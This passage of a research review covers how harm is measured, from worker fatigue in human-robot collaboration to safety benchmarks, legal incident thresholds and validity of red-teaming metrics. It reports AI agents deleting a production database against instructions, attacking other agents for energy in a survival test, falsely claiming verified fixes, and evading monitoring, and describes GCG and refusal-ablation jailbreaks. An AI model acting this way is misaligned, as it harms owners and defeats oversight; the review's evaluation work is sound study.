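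The 2019 system estimates the force in each arm muscle without electrodes, using a force sensor on the robot, cameras that track the arm, and a model of the arm's muscles. In the drilling experiment, the robot turned the workpiece when a muscle reached the 70% limit, so that a different group of muscles did the work.

Both systems infer fatigue from effort. Other researchers have compared sensor estimates with what people report, usually on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 (no exertion) to 20 (maximal exertion). In *FatigueFormer* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 30 adults held a bent elbow against a load of 20% to 80% of their maximum strength for as long as they could. Software sorted half-second pieces of the muscle signal into three states based on the reported exertion: "relaxed", "exerted" and "fatigued".

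A standard classifier scored 90% to 95% on people whose data it had trained on, but only 41% to 51% on new people. The score averages over the three states and counts both misses and false alarms. The scores for familiar people may be too high, because neighbouring pieces of signal overlap and can be split between the training and test data. The researchers' own model reached 55% to 72% on new people. A factory could therefore not rely on such a system for a new worker without first recording that worker getting tired.

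Finer levels of exertion are even harder to distinguish. In *Estimation of Resistance Training RPE using Inertial Sensors and Electromyography*, Thomas and Wahlström (2025) predicted the exertion people reported during dumbbell curls. Their best model gave the exact rating in 41% of cases and came within one point in 86%. The most useful predictor was how long people took to lower the weight. Adding muscle sensors to motion sensors improved the predictions only slightly.

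Some systems estimate fatigue from the energy a person has used. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one that tracks a worker's movements, gives tasks to the robot when estimated fatigue passes a safe limit, and returns them once the worker has recovered. Energy use is hard to measure outside a laboratory. In *Body Fat, Skin Tone, and the Accuracy of Smartwatch Caloric Expenditure Estimates* (2026), smartwatch estimates of energy use had a typical error of 15% to 25%, and for some watches the error was larger for people with more body fat.

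### How reported strain builds up and fades

Planners of human-robot work often assume a fatigue curve without checking it. Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) collected data to test such curves in *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*. Sixteen people built wooden wall panels for an hour, rested for half an hour, then repeated both. In one of the two working hours, a robot arm placed some of the timber and drove some of the screws. Participants also did mental arithmetic and inspected images on a screen. They rated their physical and mental effort every few minutes.

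During rest, strain fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the resting half of the fatigue equation. Physical strain took about 3.6 minutes to fall halfway to its resting level. During work, a straight line usually fitted the strain data about as well as a curve that levels off, so an hour was too short to show whether strain eventually levels off.

Physical recovery was slower in the second rest than in the first, so a model with a fixed recovery rate would overestimate how fresh people are later in a shift. Physical strain built up so differently from person to person that the researchers could not estimate whether the robot reduced it. Mental strain rose slightly faster with the robot, by about four extra points over an hour on a 150-point scale, which a system that tracked only muscles would not detect.

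The participants were mostly students, and their physical effort was light on average, so the curves may not hold for a hard eight-hour shift. The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether keeping fatigue below a limit prevents injuries. They were short laboratory studies that measured effort or tiredness. Peternel, Fang and colleagues say that excessive fatigue may lead to muscle and joint disorders, which is plausible.

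### The agent's own reserve

A robot also has reserves, which shrink as its battery drains and its joints wear out. In *Towards a prolonged productivity in Industry 4.0*, Lamon, Peternel and Ajoudani proposed a "robot fatigue" index for the motors in a robot's joints. It depends on how much force a task requires, how long the task lasts, the hardware and the motors' past use. The index is meant to help robots last longer, and none of its inputs concerns the people nearby.

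In simulated worlds, the usual reserves are energy and health points. A character loses health points when something injures it and dies when none are left.

An agent can also learn from its reserves. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as possible. A designer normally decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the body's needs instead, to explain how animals learn. They define a "drive", which is the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, or set point:

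D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current level of the i-th variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m control the shape. With n = m = 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = D before the action − D after it.

Take a robot that is 4 units short of charge and 3 units too hot. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

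1. It recharges fully. The drive falls to √(0² + 3²) = 3, so the reward is 2.
2. It cools down. The drive falls to 0, so the reward is 3.

The total is 5. If the robot had been cool from the start, recharging would have earned 4 instead of 2. In their review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) describe this as one need suppressing the value of meeting another.

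Now suppose the robot keeps working until it is 8 units short of charge and 6 units too hot. Its drive rises to 10, which gives a reward of −5. A technician then swaps the battery and cools the motors, which gives a reward of 10. The total is again 5, although the robot came much closer to breaking down.

Keramati and Gutkin solve this by discounting later rewards. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first route is worth 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 and the second −5 + 9 = 4. They prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing the discounted sum of deviations.

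The formula also penalises a surplus, which makes sense for temperature but less so for stored food or spare parts. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives an alternative that counts deviations on one side only, so a well-fed agent has no reason to make itself hungrier.

### When the agent's reserve reflects harm to others

The drive contains only the agent's own variables. If a heavy robot breaks someone's shin and loses no charge, its drive does not change.

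An agent's energy reserve can rise because it harms another agent. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control characters that use up energy and die when they run out. In one test, two characters stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Each could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. A monitor that tracked only the attacker's energy would have recorded an improvement when the other character died.

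The problem with the metric does not depend on these rates, which are weak evidence about how models behave in general. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what makes an agent look after another's reserve. One agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. Trained on its own drive alone, the agent hardly ever passed food. Letting it observe the partner's energy made no difference. It began to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

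D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner.

In this simulation, an agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the agent is well fed and its partner is not, passing food reduces their combined drive by about 0.5 × 2.95 = 1.5. Passing also carries a 10% chance that the agent's own energy drops, which adds about 0.3 on average, so passing is worthwhile in the short term. If both have low energy, eating reduces the combined drive by 2.95 and passing reduces it by 1.5, so the agent feeds itself first. Agents that had the combined drive and could observe the partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

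In another version, both agents moved freely, but either could have an accident and be unable to move again until the other fed it. Despite this mutual dependence, agents with separate drives did not learn to help.

An agent's depletion can still be a useful warning when the same event harms both the agent and a person. A crash that wrecks a car often injures its passengers, and a drone that runs out of power may fall on someone. In other cases, the designer has to measure the person's reserves and include them explicitly.

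### Choosing the size, the recovery rate and the owner

A small reserve makes the robot take over work that the person could do comfortably, while a large one may make it wait too long to intervene. Calibrating the reserve for each person is slow and tiring, but people differed enough in these experiments that a single value for everyone is hard to justify.

The recovery rate determines how much fatigue a break removes. In the sawing example, fatigue halves after 55 seconds of rest, while reported physical strain in the wall-panel experiment takes 3.6 minutes to halve. The tasks differ, but the gap is a reason to doubt that R = 0.5 is always cautious. If the assumed recovery is too fast, the system will send people back to work while they are still tired.

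Choosing whose reserve to track is partly a question of fairness. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a scheduler that can minimise either a team's fatigue or one individual's, and notes that someone must first decide what a fair allocation is. Suppose one schedule leaves two workers at 50% fatigue each, and another leaves them at 80% and 10%. The second schedule produces less total fatigue but leaves one worker close to exhaustion.

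The same choice arises between the worker and the robot. When the robot takes over the sawing, the worker's fatigue falls and the robot's wear rises. A system that tracked only the robot's remaining reserves would have a reason to return the sawing to the worker.

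## Scoring damage by software agents and adding it up

Instruments can measure the forces that cause fractures and muscle fatigue. Software agents, however, act through files, accounts and databases, and the same command can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Deleting temporary files frees disk space, but in one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data of a working service, despite instructions forbidding it.

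The score for such an action depends on whose losses and which kinds of harm the evaluator counts. It also depends on whether the evaluator checks the resulting state or the log of actions, and on how it treats reversible damage.

### Whose loss counts

An agent's mistake can hurt its user, its owner or a third party. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) point out that all 11 harm categories in AgentHarm, a well-known safety test, involve somebody using an agent against other people. They want testers to also count losses to the owner, defined as whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and is accountable for what it does.

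Under their definition, an agent harms its owner if the owner is worse off after the agent's actions than before, and at least one of those actions caused the change. The definition compares the outcome with the past, which creates the same problem as with the patient who had a progressive disease. Suppose an agent notices a break-in and takes a company's online shop offline for an hour. The company loses an hour's sales because of the agent, so the definition counts the shutdown as harm, even if the break-in would have cost far more.

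The evaluator also needs facts about the owner that a list of actions doesn't contain. For example, forwarding an email to an outside address is a leak unless the owner trusts the recipient. Zhang and Jiang name three such facts: which data and credentials belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts with each, and which actions the agent may take without asking.

The same event can be a loss to different parties at different times. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal then ordered the airline to pay damages, which moved the loss from the customer to the airline. Zhang and Jiang list the case as harm to the chatbot's owner, while Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a customer trusting false information. A score limited to the owner's losses would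 have been zero until the ruling. A score that includes everyone should count this loss only once.

### Categories of harm

Zhang and Jiang divide harm to owners into eight categories:

- **Credential leak:** the agent gives away passwords or access keys.
- **Infrastructure exposure:** it reveals or misconfigures the owner's systems, which makes them easier to attack.
- **Privacy exposure:** it sends personal or confidential data to people who should not have it.
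- **Inner circle leak:** it reveals client lists, merger talks or other matters that only insiders should know.
- **Asset destruction:** it deletes or corrupts data for good.
- **Exfiltration via tools:** it smuggles data out through a tool that it has permission to use, such as email.
- **Hijacking:** an attacker gains lasting control of the agent.
- **Unauthorized autonomy:** it takes an important step without the confirmation it needed.

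Some of these categories describe what the owner lost, and others describe how the loss happened. An agent that emails a password to an attacker fits both the first and the sixth. Zhang and Jiang accept that one incident may fit several categories, so adding up the categories risks counting the same damage twice.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by classifying each unsafe run in three separate ways: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Each run gets one main harm from ten categories: privacy, money, security, physical health, psychological wellbeing, reputation, the information people rely on, public services, fairness, and a last one for an agent that simply does its job badly and wastes an opportunity.

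Giving each run only one label prevents double counting but leaves out secondary harms. If an agent leaks a customer's bank details and a thief empties the account, the label records either the lost privacy or the lost money. Annotators can also label a harm that never occurred, because their rules cover consequences that were "clearly intended" as well as real ones.

Evaluators find it much harder to identify the type of harm than to recognize that a run was unsafe. *ATBench* contains 1,000 runs, of which 497 are unsafe. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, scored 76.7% at telling safe from unsafe runs, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. It identified the right harm in only 30.2% of the unsafe runs, compared with 10% for random guessing. A small model trained for this kind of diagnosis reached 40.6%. When people checked the whole dataset, they corrected five of the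 safe-or-unsafe labels and 165 of the more detailed ones. A count of unsafe runs is therefore more reliable than a breakdown by type of harm.

The lists also need to grow as agents gain new abilities. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, keeps the three questions and adds answers for two newer agents: OpenClaw, which remembers things between sessions and acts across many applications, and the coding agent Codex. One new type of harm covers compliance, law and auditability, such as an action with no proper record of who approved it. For coding agents, the paper adds a failure type called destructive workspace mutation, in which the agent edits or deletes files beyond its task. Because each run is still assigned only one main harm, a new category can take cases from the old ones. A fall in "security" harms after such a change may only mean that evaluators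 now have a better label for some of them.

### The final state and the action log

An evaluator can compare files and accounts before and after a run, or read the log of what the agent did. τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, uses the first method to judge success. An agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

The method is objective, but it misses some kinds of harm. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the final database is correct. But anyone who guessed the reference could have changed the booking, and the missing check can be detected only from the log. Comparing states can also miss a leak, since copying a file doesn't change the original.

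Logs show what the agent tried to do and what its tools reported back, which may not match what happened. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes coding agents that claim to have verified a repair without enough evidence. It also warns of chains of actions that look harmless one by one, such as reading a sensitive file, sending a message and clearing a history. Together these can amount to data theft, which an evaluator would miss by scoring each log line separately.

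In *ATBench*, language models write the tools' responses, so the evaluator has no real database to inspect, only the log. For agents that work on real systems, a tester should use the system's state to measure how much changed and the log to help determine whether the agent or somebody else changed it.

### Damage that someone can undo

Two agents that fail equally often can leave very different amounts of repair work. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

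Repair time is a sensible measure of severity, but it depends partly on the owner. The same deletion takes a few minutes to undo if there is a fresh backup and may be permanent if there is none. A tester comparing agents should give them all the same backups.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how an agent should repair damage that it has caused. They looked at agents that operate a computer much as a person does, by clicking and typing. Their study had three stages:

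1. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which such an agent had done harm. Twenty people with programming skills compared recovery plans and explained their choices. From 40 comparisons, the researchers drew eight qualities of a good plan: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a repeat, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices.
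2. They asked 230 people to rate plans on these qualities and pick the better plan in each of 1,130 pairs.
3. They built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that start with a computer already in a harmful state. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to put things right.

People in the second stage tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. Communication and the user's choices mattered more to them in scenarios about mental-health support, and speed mattered more in those about city traffic. People who rated the same pair often disagreed, which Li, CH-Wang and colleagues take as a sign that recovery involves real conflicts of values.

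The researchers then compared three versions of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version started work immediately. The other two each considered ten plans and carried out the one judged best. GPT-4.1 judged the plans in one version, using the eight qualities as a guide, and a small model trained on the 1,130 human choices judged them in the other. Human judges compared complete recoveries in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings like those used in chess.

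The version with GPT-4.1 scored 75 points higher than the basic agent, which means judges would prefer it about 61% of the time. The version with the trained model scored 120 points higher, so judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. Planning helped most when the agent had only 15 steps.

These ratings measure which recovery people preferred, not how much of the damage the agent repaired, so an agent can win every comparison and still leave most of the harm in place. The study also assumed that something had already detected the harm, which an agent in real use could not count on.

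Some damage is permanent. In one BackBench task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general chat channel instead of a private one. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues describe a recovery in which the agent deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people concerned, but it could not undo the exposure to people who had already read the data. An evaluator might score the harm as minor based only on the final state, but would score it as serious at the moment of posting. Reporting both scores would separate how much damage an agent does from how well it cleans up.

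### Severity weights and a combined score

Rabanser and colleagues calculated their safety score by running agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on the airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. They used GPT-4o to check the logs for breaches of set rules, such as accessing an account without checking the customer's identity.

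The results go into three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Compliance** is the share of tasks without a violation.
- **Harm** is 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks that have a violation. If a task has several, only the worst one counts.
- **Safety** combines the two as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm), which is the formula given earlier in different notation.

The second score is confusingly named the harm score, though it rises as harm falls. An agent whose violations are all severe has a harm score of 0. The lowest weight is 0.25, so an agent that breaks any rule can score at most 0.75.

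The severity labels can also mislead, because there are two sets of them. GPT-4o gives each error a label and a rating from 0 to 10, and the researchers then convert the rating into one of three weights, which have their own labels.

| GPT-4o's rating | Label in its instructions | Examples in its instructions | Label in the formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | Low | Wrong output, minor failures | Low | 0.25 |
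| 3.5 to 5.5 | Medium | Repeated failures, resource problems | Low | 0.25 |
| 6 to 8 | High | Exposure of personal data, security problems | Medium | 0.5 |
| 8.5 to 10 | Critical | Destructive operations, data loss | High | 1.0 |

An exposure of personal data that GPT-4o rates "high" therefore counts half as much as a destroyed database, and only twice as much as a minor failure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and that a language model's safety ratings may be unreliable.

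### What the 15 models did

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. On the customer-service tasks, every model's most common violation was charging, refunding or crediting the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often than the older ones, and high-severity violations were rare.

Financial errors can be measured in dollars, but the three weights don't account for the dollar amount. If GPT-4o gives a $5 overcharge and a $500 overcharge the same severity, they add the same amount to the total. For financial errors, a tester could report the sum in dollars alongside the score.

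Mistakes in the test also affected the results. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the remaining 26 and compared these with results from the full set. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose, and safety and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success) improved for almost every model. Consistency between repeated runs and robustness to changed conditions did not reliably improve.

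A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident, which explains the change in predictability. Safety may have improved for a similar reason. If the instructions leave the correct refund unclear, an evaluator may treat a reasonable refund as a violation. Some of the damage in a benchmark's totals may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

The smaller set gives less information about rare events. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Tallinn crossing, 130 runs without a severe violation would still be compatible with a rate of one run in 43. The real uncertainty is greater because five attempts at the same task are not independent.

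### Two agents that both score 0.96

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A commits six low violations, three medium ones and one high one, each in a different task. Agent B commits four high violations and no others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10 | 4 |
| Sum of the weights | 6 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 4 | 4 × 1.0 = 4 |
| Average weight per violation | 0.4 | 1.0 |
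| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Harm score | 0.60 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 − 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.96 | 1 − 0.04 × 1.0 = 0.96 |

If a high violation means a destroyed database, Agent B has destroyed four databases and Agent A has destroyed one. Few owners would consider the two agents equally good. Agent B would even score better on compliance alone.

The totals tie only because the weights count one high violation the same as two low ones and a medium one combined. If losing a database is 100 times as bad as a low violation, the high weight should be 25. The totals are then 28 for Agent A and 100 for Agent B, so B does more than three times as much damage. If testers publish the number of violations at each level, readers can apply their own weights.

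The harm score can also improve when an agent gets worse. Suppose Agent B commits ten low violations in addition to its four high ones. The average weight falls from 1.0 to 6.5 ÷ 14 = 0.46, so its harm score rises from 0 to 0.54. Its safety score correctly falls from 0.96 to 0.935. The harm score therefore makes sense only alongside the compliance score.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their reliability average and treat any decline in it as the breach of a hard limit. This makes sense because averaging could hide a large increase in damage. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, alongside consistency, predictability and robustness, a drop in the safety score from 0.96 to 0.76 would mean six times as much weighted damage but would lower the overall score by only 0.05. But with safety left out, a buyer who reads only the overall score learns nothing about it.

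### Adding up harm across people

The safety score adds up tasks regardless of who bears the damage. Suppose an agent that handles bills overcharges 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers by the same amount. The total is the same whether it picks them at random or they all belong to one group, such as people who write in a second language. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues use these numbers to argue that a simple sum is not enough, since people would judge the two cases very differently.

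One proposal is to add a penalty, α, to the total when particular groups bear an unfair share of the harm. The analyst lists these groups in advance, and the penalty applies if the average harm in any of them exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set amount, β.

If each overcharge counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm over all customers is 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01. If the agent picks customers at random, the group's expected average is also 0.01 and the total stays at 1,000. If all the overcharged customers belong to the group, which has 5,000 members, its average is 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. With β set to 0.05 and α to 500, the total becomes 1,500.

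The penalty applies only to the groups on the list. A group just above the limit adds 500, while a group just below it adds nothing. If every available option harms some listed group, each total includes the same penalty, and the simple sum again decides the comparison.

A related problem arises when one policy is certain to harm a particular person and another gives each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same harm. Both have an expected harm of 1 unit, but Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found it especially troubling to put all the risk on one victim. The penalty can cover this case too, because a listed "group" may be a single person. It is based on expected harm, so it doesn't apply to the policy that spreads the risk equally, although somebody may still get hurt.

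### Small probabilities

Beckers and colleagues also discuss probability weighting, which Heidari and colleagues proposed for comparing policies. A weighting function w replaces each probability with the importance people give it. If each harm is 1 unit, the total changes from p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ to w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ).

The result depends on whether people overweight or underweight small chances. If they treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as 2 in 1,000, the policy that spreads the risk over 1,000 people has a weighted harm of 2 and looks worse than the policy with a certain victim, which has a weighted harm of 1. If they treat the chance as half its actual size, the spread policy has a weighted harm of 0.5 and looks better. Weighting therefore cannot replace the penalty as a way of objecting to a single victim.

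Beckers and colleagues illustrate weighting with the speed of a driverless car. At the speed limit, a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the passenger. At 80% of the limit, the chance is one in two million. They give a quick, safe trip a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. They judge harm against a default utility of 1.

In one trip in two million, the faster speed leads to a death that the slower speed would have avoided, so its expected harm is about 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5. The slower speed harms the passenger by 0.1 on nearly every trip, so its expected harm is about 0.1. The slower speed has the lower expected harm, yet most people drive at the limit and would want their car to do so. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by giving the tiny probability a weight of zero, which reduces the expected harm of the faster speed to zero.

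This describes how people behave, but it is a poor rule for a manufacturer. Over 100 million trips, the faster speed would cause about 50 more deaths, and a weight of zero leaves all of them out of the total. Similarly, if a software agent runs millions of times a day, the company that operates it may regularly see failures that are too rare for any one user to worry about.

People can also give small risks too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which significantly increased deaths. Beckers and colleagues note research suggesting that people often give rare events too little weight when they know them from experience and too much when they know them from descriptions.

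They use this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, if the risk comes from driving to buy headache pills. But when the same risk comes from a poisonous gas, it seems worse than the one death, which makes the ranking circular. The expected number of deaths is five in both versions. Beckers and colleagues reply that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the frightening risk of gas, and so weigh the two risks differently.

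### Damage thresholds in law

Legislators turn amounts of damage into categories because some legal questions, such as whether a company must report an incident, need a yes or no answer. One category in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of the most advanced AI models, is "catastrophic risk". As enacted, the law sets the threshold at the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

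This method of adding up harm is unusual. It counts a serious injury the same as a death. It totals harm to people and damage to property separately, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below both thresholds. It also doesn't add up harm across separate incidents, however many there are.

Developers must assess this risk, but their duty to report incidents starts at lower levels of damage. They must report even a single injury if it results from losing control of a model or from the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if it has not hurt anyone, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether an incident is reportable can therefore depend more on its cause than its size. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency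 Law for Frontier Models* gives the deadline as usually 15 days, or 24 hours for the most urgent cases. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from its public records law, so outside researchers cannot review them one by one as Teoh and colleagues did with crash reports.

The European Union's AI Act has no body count or sum of money in its definition of a serious incident. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

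- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death counts as a serious incident, but harm to property counts only if it is "serious". The article on reporting these incidents was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission published draft guidance on the definitions in September 2025.

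A separate reporting template covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

| Damage | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
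| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines do not rank incidents by severity, since the deadline for a death is five times as long as the one for a power cut that meets the definition. They may reflect how quickly the authorities need to act, because a failure in a power grid or computer network can still be spreading.

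Most of the violations that Rabanser and colleagues counted would fall far below these thresholds. Even millions of small losses might not add up to California's. If an agent overcharged ten million customers by $20 each, and a court treated all the overcharges as a single incident, the total would be $200 million, a fifth of the threshold.

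## Checking that a metric measures harm

A violation count or fatigue index can be precise and still fail to track harm. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what people say it measures. It differs from reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, defines most of those in the table.

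| Kind of validity | What the tester asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the test items look right? | A request for tips on dating apps looks out of place in a test of harmful requests |
| Content | Do the items cover the whole concept? | A safety test for delivery robots needs some road crossings |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing? | Two tests of obedience to harmful requests should rank models alike |
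| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other things? | A safety score should not simply repeat a score for general knowledge |
| Predictive | Does the score predict later events? | Roads with more hard braking should have more crashes |
| Ecological | Does the result hold in real conditions? | A pain threshold for slow pressure may not hold for a sudden knock |

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the intended concept, in this case harm. The sensible order is to state the concept, examine the test items, compare evaluators, and then compare the score with later events. Agreement between evaluators means little until the items have been checked, because two evaluators can agree perfectly about items that have nothing to do with harm.

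### Stating the concept

The most common harm metric for language models is the attack success rate, the share of red-teaming attempts that an evaluator judges successful. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported such a rate, to find out what "successful" means.

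Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 (30%) gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judging model. In most of these papers, the definition of harm therefore came from a dataset, classifier or prompt that someone else had written.

A metric can be precisely defined and still not measure harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that calls a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule consistently, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

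A single score may also combine several concepts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined how 81 models answered 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the score reflected one general tendency to refuse, a single number per model, together with each item's difficulty, should predict which items the model passes.

The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model that used one number per language model had a prediction error of 0.32. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.26. Two language models with the same HarmBench score can therefore differ in which harmful requests they refuse. This finding comes from 81 models and might not hold for others.

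### Checking the test items

Some requests that are meant to be harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

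Without any attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests. These rates are less alarming than they look, because some of the answers counted as failures were reasonable responses to reasonable questions. Faulty items can also make agent test results misleading, as with the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues had to remove.

A benchmark may cover too little even if every item in it is sound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks. In 68%, each test was a single exchange with the model, which cannot reveal harm an agent does over a long series of actions. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

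A dataset can also fail to distinguish between the systems being tested because its items are too easy. Stewart and colleagues began with four datasets of harmful requests but dropped three because the average pass rate on each was between 92% and 94%. Such datasets may still be useful for testing weaker models.

Another quick check is to score a system that makes no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a test in which a model reads 571 logs of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe logs that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the logs are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has values of 1 and 0.527, which give

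F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than a baseline that gives the same answer for every log, although all of them could tell safe logs from unsafe ones to some extent. The baseline scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe logs.

### Eight evaluators on the same outputs

Once the items are sound, the tester has to check the evaluator. Wan and colleagues gave identical outputs to eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed. To produce the outputs, they used two attacks to try to make two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The GCG attack adds a computed string of characters to the request, and refusal-direction ablation alters the model's internal processing to suppress refusals.

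The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack by hand and judged 48 of them harmful. The table compares the evaluators with these labels.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
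| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
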